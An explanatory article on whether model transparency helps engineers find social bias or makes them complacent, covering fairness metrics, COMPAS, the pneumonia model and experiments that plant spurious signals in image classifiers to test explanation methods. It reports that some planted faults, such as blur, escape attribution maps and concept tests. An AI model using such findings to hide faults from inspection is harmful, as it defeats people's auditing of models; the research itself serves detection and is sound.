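# Does making AI models transparent help engineers find and fix social bias, or make them complacent?

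## What an engineer can see of a model, and what social bias in it means

Engineers who build machine-learning models can often examine how a model reaches its outputs by reading its parameters, running a tool that explains a decision, or mapping what goes on inside it. Researchers disagree about whether this transparency helps engineers find and fix social bias or leads them to trust the model and check it less. Social bias is a systematic disadvantage that a model's outputs or errors place on a group, such as women or migrants.

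Both answers are plausible, because each has findings behind it. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, describe a 1990s project in which researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them. One of their models consisted of rules that a person could read, and according to those rules, asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was in the data because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers caught the fault because they could read the rules.

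But Vaughan and Wallach also describe an experiment they ran with collaborators, in which people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The participants, recruited online, were using the model to help estimate apartment prices, and those who saw the weights probably had too much to take in. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. Neither group were engineers, and much of the dispute is about whether engineers behave the same way.

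### The parts of a model

Suppose a welfare office builds a model to choose which applications to investigate, as Amsterdam did. Its engineers collect past applications whose outcomes they know. Each application is a row of facts, called input features, such as income, age, household size and postcode. The model is a formula that turns these features into an output, here a score for how likely the claim is to be wrongful. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters.

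Training sets those numbers. A program compares the model's outputs with the known outcomes and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, usually many times over. If the past records contain a pattern involving migrants or single mothers, training can put it into the parameters even if nobody writes a rule about either group.

### What engineers can look at

Some models are simple enough in form that an engineer can read them directly. These are glass-box models, and the plainest is the linear model:

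y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Here y is the output, a₀ a baseline, each x a feature and each k its coefficient. Training picks the coefficients that bring y closest to the known outcomes. A coefficient's sign shows whether a higher value of the feature raises or lowers the output, and its size shows by how much per unit. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that when features overlap, the coefficients no longer adequately show what each feature contributes, which matters a good deal for bias. If rent and income rise together, training can divide the weight between them in many ways and get nearly the same predictions.

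A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Training fits one curve per feature, and the model adds up their values. An engineer can therefore plot each curve separately and see, say, that the risk score rises until age 30 and then falls. The explainable boosting machine is a similar model. Training builds its curves from a long series of small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions), taking the features in turn. Each tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. Trees can capture jumps that smoother methods would miss, as *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* explains for models of patient risk. The machine seems to give up little accuracy in exchange for being readable. *Machine learning identifies ICU outcome predictors in a multicenter COVID-19 cohort* describes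 its performance as comparable to that of random forests, which are collections of trees that are together too large to read.

For other models engineers turn to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. The common ones work as follows.

- SHAP divides the credit for one output among the features, by estimating how much the output changes on average when a feature joins each possible set of the others.
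- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one case, runs them through the model and fits a small linear model to the results.
- A partial dependence plot comes from giving every case in a dataset the same value of one feature, averaging the model's outputs, and repeating this for other values.
- Image attribution maps colour the parts of a picture that influenced the output most. Gradient methods compute how much the output would shift with a tiny change in each pixel; occlusion methods cover one patch at a time and record how far the score drops.
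- A concept test such as TCAV starts from example pictures of a concept, stripes for instance, finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates them from other pictures, and measures how sensitive a prediction is to a step in that direction.

The last of these involves looking inside a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit outputs a number called its activation. An internal feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to an attribute people can name, such as the sex of the person a text describes. Researchers can find these patterns by training a small classifier to predict the attribute from the activations. They can also train a second network to reconstruct the activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, then name each entry after the inputs that activate it.

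In their basic use, SHAP and LIME are local, meaning that they explain one output. The curves of an additive model are global, since they describe the model's behaviour on every case. Social bias is a pattern across many decisions, so a local explanation can show that postcode counted against one applicant without showing that migrants as a group get worse outcomes. Yet when Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, they found that the organisations were using local methods, most often feature importance scores. None of the interviewees reported deploying a global method.

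### Proxies, spurious correlations and drift

Protected attributes are characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity, on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. Engineers can delete these attributes from the data, but a remaining input, such as a postcode or first name, may still be correlated with ethnicity. That input is then called a proxy, and it can lead to the same bias even though it is not itself protected.

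*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) states an exact limit on removing proxies. Suppose the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. If engineers transform the features to remove every trace of the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, the features can no longer predict the outcome at all. Partial removal can keep some of that predictive power, but the trade-off worsens as the gap between the groups grows. A proxy is often also a relevant input, so somebody has to decide how much of it to give up.

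A spurious correlation predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task, so there is no reason to keep it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* shows that attribution maps for models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays often highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right on the film, because the images of sick and healthy patients came from different sources with different styles of marker. A spurious correlation does not necessarily harm any social group, but it can if the pattern is more common in one group.

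Distribution drift is a change, after training, in the people or cases a model is used on. A welfare model trained on one year's applicants may treat a newly arrived group badly, even if nobody could have found the fault at launch. The data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed worried about drift. One organisation could already compute how far each feature had drifted, but wanted to compare that with how much each feature influenced the model, which it hoped explanations would show.

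### Counting errors by group

An outcome test by group compares a model's decisions or errors across groups and needs no view of its insides. It starts from the confusion matrix, a table of four counts:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in order | true negatives (TN) | false positives (FP) |
| Claim wrongful | false negatives (FN) | true positives (TP) |

Analysts draw at least four different measures of harm from it:

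- share flagged = (TP + FP) / total, the fraction of the group that the model picks out;
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the fraction flagged among people whose claims are in order;
- false discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP), the fraction of flagged people whose claims are in order;
- false positive share = FP / total, the fraction of the whole group that the model flags wrongly.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that the model flags the same share of each group. The four-fifths rule in US employment law is similar. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule, under which a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate. Equalised odds instead requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The false negative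 rate is the fraction of wrongful claims that the model misses.

An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Two groups have 1,000 people each, with 200 wrongful claims in group A and 100 in group B, and a model catches 60% of the wrongful claims in each group.

| | Group A | Group B, if false discovery rates match | Group B, if false positive rates match |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 120 | 60 | 60 |
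| False positives | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Share flagged | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4.4% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| False positive share | 8% | 4% | 9% |

In the last column, the model flags fewer people in group B than in group A but wrongly flags more people in group B, so which group it disadvantages depends on the row used to compare them.

No cleverer model gets round this, because the measures are tied together. Write p for the true rate, or base rate, of wrongful claims in a group. The false positive share is then the false positive rate times (1 − p). If p differs between groups, equal false positive rates mean unequal false positive shares, unless the model flags nobody wrongly. So the four measures cannot in general all be equal across groups when true rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived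 the better-known relation, which in the terms above reads:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

With equal false discovery rates and unequal p, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both match.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label meant the same for both groups because about the same fraction of those who got it reoffended. Both were right about the numbers. In the Broward County data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with that gap the tool could not have met both standards.

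Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar conflict for scores without a cut-off. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, urges analysts to examine the true rates before relying on parity. Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on the list fails some other test. Few engineers would aim for such a strict standard of fairness, but a claim to have found or removed bias still means little unless it names the measure used.

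The true rates are themselves hard to measure. An office learns of wrongful claims mainly where it has looked for them, and past hiring decisions are a poor record of who would have done the job well. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a finding by Sariola and colleagues (2026) that resampling hiring data to equalise the groups' rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but a gap of about 10% remained when they measured with data from audit studies.

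### Over-trust, complacency and automation bias

The worry that transparency makes engineers complacent also needs separate measures. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People may trust a system but have no time to use it, or rely on one they dislike. Over-trust here means relying on a model or tool more than its reliability warrants. To show it, researchers have to establish how often the model is right, and record how often people follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. A questionnaire about confidence is not enough. A rise in agreement with the model is not enough either, because it may be an improvement if people had been ignoring good advice.

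Complacency means checking a system less than one should because it seems to be working well. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned. Researchers have often inferred complacency from missed errors. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report the objection that this is circular, and describe an alternative, which is to compare how often people check with how often they ideally would. That comparison requires a log of checks or eye-tracking, and a defensible standard for how much checking is enough. The standard is hard to set because checking a very reliable system less often may be rational.

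Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Drift makes complacency more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that a usually reliable model may meet an unfamiliar kind of case and give a confident wrong answer that a busy clinician does not question. Explanations might reduce complacency or increase it. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when people got no explanation of the system's behaviour, which suggests that explanations do not always increase complacency.

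Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even against contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in a discussion of biased hiring advice. The definition covers both missing a problem because the machine did not report it and acting on a wrong recommendation. A study of automation bias must give participants access to the contrary evidence and include a comparison group that sees the same evidence without the machine's output. Otherwise, participants may have made mistakes only because the case was difficult.

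Relying on a model means different things for users and engineers. A user, such as a caseworker or a doctor, receives outputs and can follow or override them one at a time. An engineer can change the model by dropping a feature, collecting more data, retraining it or moving the cut-off score, or can refuse to release it. A complacent engineer might, for example, skip the outcome test by group because the curves looked sensible, which is harder to detect in a laboratory than a wrong guess about an apartment. There are therefore fewer experiments on engineers, though Kaur and colleagues ran one with data scientists.

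Engineers also see most of the explanations. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on building machine-learning systems, notes that studies have repeatedly found that end users do not want technical details. In the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations, which helped them audit models before release and check whether the most important features made sense. Some executives also pressed for explanations, and in places producing them had become a formality.

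## Why a readable model should expose bias, and why it might not

The main argument for transparency is that it lets engineers check whether a model's most important features make sense. An engineer can see which inputs drive the output, and in which direction, and compare this with what people in the field know. If an input matters when it should not, or pushes the output the wrong way, the engineer can remove it or correct its weight before anyone relies on the model. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, go further and call explainability the foundation of every other aim of responsible AI, including fairness. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European think tank on regulation, lists finding and reducing bias among the things data science teams do with explanations. These teams also have more expertise and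 time than most users.

Take an invented hiring model. An employer scores applicants by the formula

score = test result − 2 × (career gap)

where the career gap is 1 for anyone who has spent a long spell out of work and 0 for everyone else. The employer accepts applicants who score 6 or more. An engineer can see at once that a gap costs two points, and can delete the term if time out of work has nothing to do with the job. In a neural network trained on the same applications, the same penalty could lie in thousands of parameters, and nobody would find it by reading them.

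### The pneumonia model

The best-known evidence that this works comes from the pneumonia project of the 1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), describes the project in detail and repeats the work with newer methods. The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had picked up the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive value.

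The researchers also knew ways to fix the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients. They still decided against using the networks because they worried about other patterns of the same kind that nobody knew about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and done well, in which case a network would have recommended sending them home.

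Caruana and colleagues then trained a generalised additive model, with a few terms for pairs of features, on data from the same project. It had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests. The model again gave patients with asthma a lower risk. An engineer can repair this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph by hand. Deleting a term does not shift the average score, because training centres every term on zero.

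The curves also showed two problems that the 1990s researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients too get care early. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American science society AAAS, suggests that the old neural network had also learned the chest-pain pattern. Nobody knew, because the readable rules happened not to include chest pain. So building a readable model alongside an opaque one exposes only the patterns that the readable one contains.

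This is good evidence that engineers can find faults they were not looking for. But it is a case study by the people who built the method, with no comparison group. Finding the fault also depended on outside knowledge. Doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the engineers had to know what the model was for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under their usual care. It needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

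Reading the model was a better check for the asthma fault than an outcome test by group, which would probably have missed it. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, so a model that predicts a low risk for them makes few errors about them. Deleting the asthma term would make the model look worse on the test data.

### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that engineers should build glass-box models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding post hoc explanations to opaque ones. An explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because engineers could then use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the engineer does not know which cases those are. An engineer looking for a fault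 then has to troubleshoot both the original model and the explanation.

Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs almost perfectly can be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin again uses COMPAS as an example. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks race may affect its scores only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call a model like ProPublica's a summary of predictions, and keep the word "explanation" for an account of what the original model computes.

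The usual reply is that opaque models are more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth where the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models and then correcting the data brought significant improvements. For Broward County, a program called CORELS produced a complete model of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for

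- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,
- anyone with more than three.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and the two have similar true and false positive rates.

Rudin claims that bias is much easier to detect and debate in a model like this. This is plainly true of sex bias, since anyone can see that the first rule treats young men and young women differently, and can argue about whether it should. Racial bias is harder to detect. Rudin notes that age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the recidivism datasets, but nobody can tell from reading the three rules how many more black defendants than white defendants the rules wrongly flag.

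Keeping a model short has a cost of its own. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set at 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A rule that corrects predictions for a group of fewer than 1 in 100 people cannot do that, even if the model is wrong about every one of them. Rudin also concedes that glass-box models take more computation and more knowledge of the field, and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them.

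### What the coefficient leaves out

Suppose that half of the men and half of the women who apply to the invented employer score 7 on the test, that the rest score 9, and that people with and without gaps do equally well. The model accepts everyone without a gap. It accepts applicants with a gap only if they scored 9, so it rejects half of them. If g is the share of a group with gaps, the group's acceptance rate is 1 − g/2.

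| | Men | Women | Women, some years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a career gap | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Average points lost to gaps | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Share accepted | 95% | 70% | 90% |

At first the employer accepts 95% of men and 70% of women. The women's rate is 74% of the men's, which falls short of the four-fifths rule. Yet the model does not use sex as an input, and it deducts the same two points from everyone with a gap. The engineer can't see the 25-percentage-point difference from the model alone, without knowing how many of the male and female applicants have gaps. In *Beyond XAI*, Pi (2023) makes a similar complaint about explanation tools. They often check whether a model uses features tied to a protected attribute, but not whether the data are biased. Pi likens this to "fairness through unawareness", the hope that a model that does not receive sex as an input cannot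 disadvantage either sex.

An engineer also can't tell the size of the harm from the size of the coefficient. With a penalty of one point or less, everyone gets in. Any penalty above one point and up to three produces the same 95% and 70%, and anything above three produces 90% and 40%. Lowering the penalty from two points to one would therefore remove the whole difference, while raising it from two to three would change nobody's result.

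The summary of predictions that Rudin warns about would be more useful here. A linear model that predicts acceptance from test result and sex, leaving out the gap, puts women's chance of acceptance 25 points lower than men's. This is a false account of how the employer's formula works, but someone looking for social bias needs that number, which amounts to an outcome test by group.

Once the engineer has that number, they can use the formula to find where the difference comes from, which the outcome test doesn't show. Men and women both average 8 on the test, but gaps lower men's scores by 0.2 points on average and women's by 1.2, so the whole difference in scores comes from gaps. Pi describes how engineers can use SHAP similarly on more complicated models, dividing a fairness measure such as the demographic parity difference among the inputs. Engineers need to know each person's sex for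 this, or at least have a good sample of people whose sex is known.

Engineers still have to decide whether to delete the term for employment gaps. If gaps predict poor work, deleting it will make the model worse at predicting performance, but if past managers simply disliked gaps, deleting it may do no harm. The coefficient would look the same in both cases. Deleting the input and retraining may not be enough either, because Caruana and colleagues warn that this changes the curves of correlated features. If the employer also records months worked in the past five years, the retrained model could bring back most of the penalty through that feature.

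A penalty for a career gap is harder to catch than the asthma weight because it looks reasonable. The asthma weight stood out because it had the wrong sign, and doctors knew it. The career-gap penalty has the sign that many managers would expect, so an engineer scanning for surprises would pass over it. Reading a model exposes where it departs from what people in a field believe, so it works least well when the field shares the model's bias.

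The other limit is drift, a change in the applicants over time. In the last column of the table, the share of women with gaps has fallen to 20% and the employer accepts 90% of women, though no parameter has changed. If the share had instead risen to 80%, the acceptance rate would have dropped to 60%, and an engineer who reread the formula every month would have seen the same two-point penalty each time. Only current data on applicants can reveal such a change. The formula does at least narrow down what to monitor, because applicants' characteristics can affect their scores only through test results and gaps.

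### How seeing more could lead to checking less

So far the engineer has been diligent. Researchers have proposed several ways in which transparency might make engineers less so.

People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* warns that explainability can make a system seem more trustworthy than it is. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, say part of the problem is that researchers first developed explanations to persuade a sceptical public to accept their systems' recommendations, and kept judging explanations by the trust they produced. Gajos and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, propose that people form general rules about when to follow the AI and rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation. An engineer might form the rule that glass-box models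 are safe.

A related mistake is to read more into an explanation than is there. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that the explanations people understood most easily were also likely to mislead them about things the explanations left unspecified. Someone who sees that the hiring formula deducts the same two points from men and women for a gap could easily make this mistake and conclude that the model treats the sexes equally.

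Other models show more than a person can take in. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. Rudin estimates that a person can handle about seven things at once. The apartment-price experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) is probably a case of such overload. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, but some measures of importance can hide bias. If engineers rank terms by how much accuracy drops without them, a term that harms a small group will sit near the bottom, where engineers are unlikely to look. Ranking by the largest effect on any one patient would move it up the list. Caruana and colleagues found that a combination of measures worked well.

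Engineers may also notice an oddity and explain it away, using the same expert knowledge that could help them recognise it as a fault. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that patients at the first jump had recently retired and changed their insurance, and that doctors treat people over 85 differently. They treat these explanations as guesses, and suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. A busier engineer could accept the same explanations without testing them. Some data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, explained oddities away like this.

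Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) present the most developed of these theories in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. It rests on bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and attention and so settle for a good enough option instead of comparing them all, which psychologists call satisficing. Kaur and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. A practitioner has to say what change would turn a 37-year-old passenger's prediction from survival to death. Raising the age to 70 sounds right, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it is wrong for this passenger, who was travelling first class. Cutting the fare from about $53 to $10 also sounds right, and it is correct. A practitioner who stops at the first plausible answer cannot tell whether it is correct.

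Without a tool, practitioners would have to choose a method, write the code and look at the data themselves. Kaur and colleagues suspect that ready-made plots let them skip this work and so miss things they might have noticed while doing it. In the hiring example, "mostly the test, with a small deduction for gaps" describes the formula well enough, and an engineer who is satisfied with that description has no reason to ask which applicants have gaps.

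None of this is inevitable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which well-designed explanations made outputs easier to verify and so improved how people relied on them. People may check more if checking takes less effort. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) similarly distinguishes explanations that are merely fluent, which can create an illusion of understanding, from those that show people where the model's reasoning differs from their own. The asthma rule was useful in this second way because it contradicted what its readers believed.

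### What each view predicts

Davis and colleagues propose a way to settle such questions. Researchers give everyone the same model and the same task, such as working out why the model made a mistake, but show the explanation only to a randomly chosen group. They establish the right answers beforehand and compare how well the two groups do. If the groups don't differ significantly, Davis and colleagues would reject the claim that the explanation is useful, though a small experiment can easily miss a real benefit. The two views lead to roughly the following predictions about engineers and bias.

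| Compared with engineers who lack the explanation | If transparency helps | If it breeds complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | More | No more, or fewer |
| Time spent | Perhaps less, without more missed faults | Less, with more missed faults |
| Outcome tests by group | As many, and better aimed | Fewer |
| Confidence | Higher mainly when they are right | Higher whether they are right or wrong |
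| Difference between groups after repair | Smaller | Little changed |

Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which marked the type of machine, and asserts that this could never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even a post hoc explanation. Kaur and colleagues, in contrast, predicted that practitioners given static plots would spend less time and effort and answer less accurately. They registered their predictions for *Interpretability Gone Bad* before collecting data, and hoped that interactive tools would lead practitioners to spend more time and answer more accurately.

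Time is weak evidence on its own, because an engineer who finishes sooner may be efficient or careless, and only the count of missed faults can show which. Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee a fix, since an engineer may spot the career-gap penalty, judge it reasonable and release the model.

An experiment's result also depends on the kind of fault researchers plant. Transparency has a good chance of helping if the fault resembles the asthma rule, with a visible weight that contradicts common knowledge. Engineers can find a fault like the career gap only by getting data on who the applicants are, so the experiment has to let them get it.

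## Tests of whether explanation methods reveal a bias that is there

An explanation can help an engineer find a fault only if it shows the fault. To test whether it does, researchers plant a fault by altering the training data so that the model learns a pattern they chose. They then confirm that the model relies on the pattern and check whether the explanation shows it. They can't run this test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows for certain what it relies on and so nobody can judge whether its explanation is correct.

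Some early demonstrations were encouraging. The inventors of LIME, for example, used it to show that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But in several later studies, practitioners struggled to use explanations to find such faults. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue that the results conflicted because explanations had mostly worked when people already suspected a particular fault.

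### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a neural network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. To recreate this situation, they trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in the knee, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. In each task they added a signal to the images of one class only. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put a tag for the hospital "MGH" on the images of children who had not reached puberty.

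They then checked that each network had picked up the planted signal, using what they call a spurious score. For the tag, they took images that had no tag and that the model had placed in some other class, and calculated

spurious score = share of these images that the model moves to the pre-puberty class once the tag is added

A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The score doesn't depend on any explanation, so the researchers could use it to judge the explanations.

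They made three comparisons:

- For a known signal, they explained the faulty model's output on a tagged image and compared the result with a correct explanation, which would highlight the tag and nothing else.
- For an unknown signal, they compared the faulty model's explanations with the normal model's on clean images. If the two look alike, an engineer who has only clean images has nothing to notice.
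- For false alarms, they compared the two models' explanations on tagged images. If these look alike, the normal model also appears to rely on the tag.

They first tested four kinds of attribution map. Three are closely related: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one. The fourth, guided backpropagation, keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the network. The researchers compared maps using an index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The results for the hand X-rays follow.

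| | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal (low is good) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag but missed the blur. Across the three tasks, the known-signal scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The maps also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it, so an engineer who sees a bright tag can't conclude that the model uses it. Guided backpropagation had the best known-signal scores for the tag, but its maps looked much the same for faulty and normal models. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier research in which methods of this kind produced the same maps whatever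 the later layers of the network had learned.

The result for unknown signals is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak on the researchers' scale, so the gradient maps of faulty and normal models did differ on clean images. But an engineer who has no normal model for comparison can make little use of that difference, and it doesn't identify a tag that is absent from the image. Two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps, and this measure doesn't show how different they would be.

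With TCAV, the concept test, the outcome depended on which concepts the engineer thought to try. When the researchers supplied tagged images as a concept, TCAV revealed that the model relied on the tag. It worked for the stripes too, but not for the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal models for any of the signals. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the maps. The researchers also tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats these as concepts, so that nobody has to name one beforehand. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. (Sparse-feature methods, which collect patterns from the network's own activity, also aim to do without a list of suspects.)

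Influence functions explain an output by ranking the training examples that affected it most. Given a tagged X-ray and a faulty model, the method ranked more tagged X-rays near the top. But the engineer has to choose a tagged X-ray first and then notice what the top examples share. A common quality check was also misleading. It counts the top-ranked examples that belong to the same class as the image, and this count rose for faulty models because the tagged examples all came from one class.

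This is only partly bad news for social bias, because engineers know in advance to test for sex and ethnicity, much as the TCAV users who tested for the tag knew to look for it. A proxy that nobody suspects is more like the unknown tag. A diffuse proxy, such as poorer image quality from an underfunded hospital, would resemble the blur, which the attribution maps and TCAV missed even when the researchers knew it was there.

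### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier they saw for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Adebayo and colleagues randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals, and compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition in which people saw only the model's predictions.

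| Median rating | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A good explanation should have led people to reject the faulty model. Only those who had been told about the signals and saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. Among people who had not been told, no explanation brought the median below 3, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for this group.

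The same figures are evidence against the view that explanations make people complacent, because people with explanations rated the faulty model lower than the control group did. Among those not told about the signals, its median rating was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one, and all three differences were statistically significant. People shown training examples may have been wary in general, since they also gave the normal model a 3. Those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a 4, so they seem to have noticed something about the faulty one. A median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure, but in this study the explanations made people slightly more cautious about a faulty model without enabling them to reject it.

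### Information that people cannot see

The failure might lie with the explanations, if they contain no trace of the fault, or with the people reading them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested the explanations separately by replacing the human reader with a program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and had it guess, from one explanation at a time, whether each of the other 60 networks was faulty. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and would mean that the classifier found nothing useful in the explanations.

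The scores were all above 0.5, often far above. Using attribution maps, the classifier spotted faulty networks 99% to 100% of the time on one set of shapes and 72% to 83% on the other. The rates were 68% to 89% with influential training examples and 57% to 74% with concept methods. On the first set, the classifier could detect the fault from the maps even for images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that a person might use.

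They also criticise the measures used in the earlier experiments. When they replaced the maps with random noise, the known-signal score was still 0.965, against 1.000 for an ideal explanation. A divergence score clearly shows that the noise is worthless. It can also be used to compare maps with concepts or training examples, which the similarity measures don't allow because each type of explanation needs a different one.

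So post hoc explanations may contain more evidence of a fault than people can get out of them, which perhaps changes where to look for a remedy. But the classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the fault it was meant to detect, and an engineer with such a collection would already know about the fault. The scores also come from toy images. A useful detector would have to recognise faults that weren't in its training data, so the reply doesn't give engineers a way to find an unknown fault.

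### How a discriminatory model can produce a flat curve

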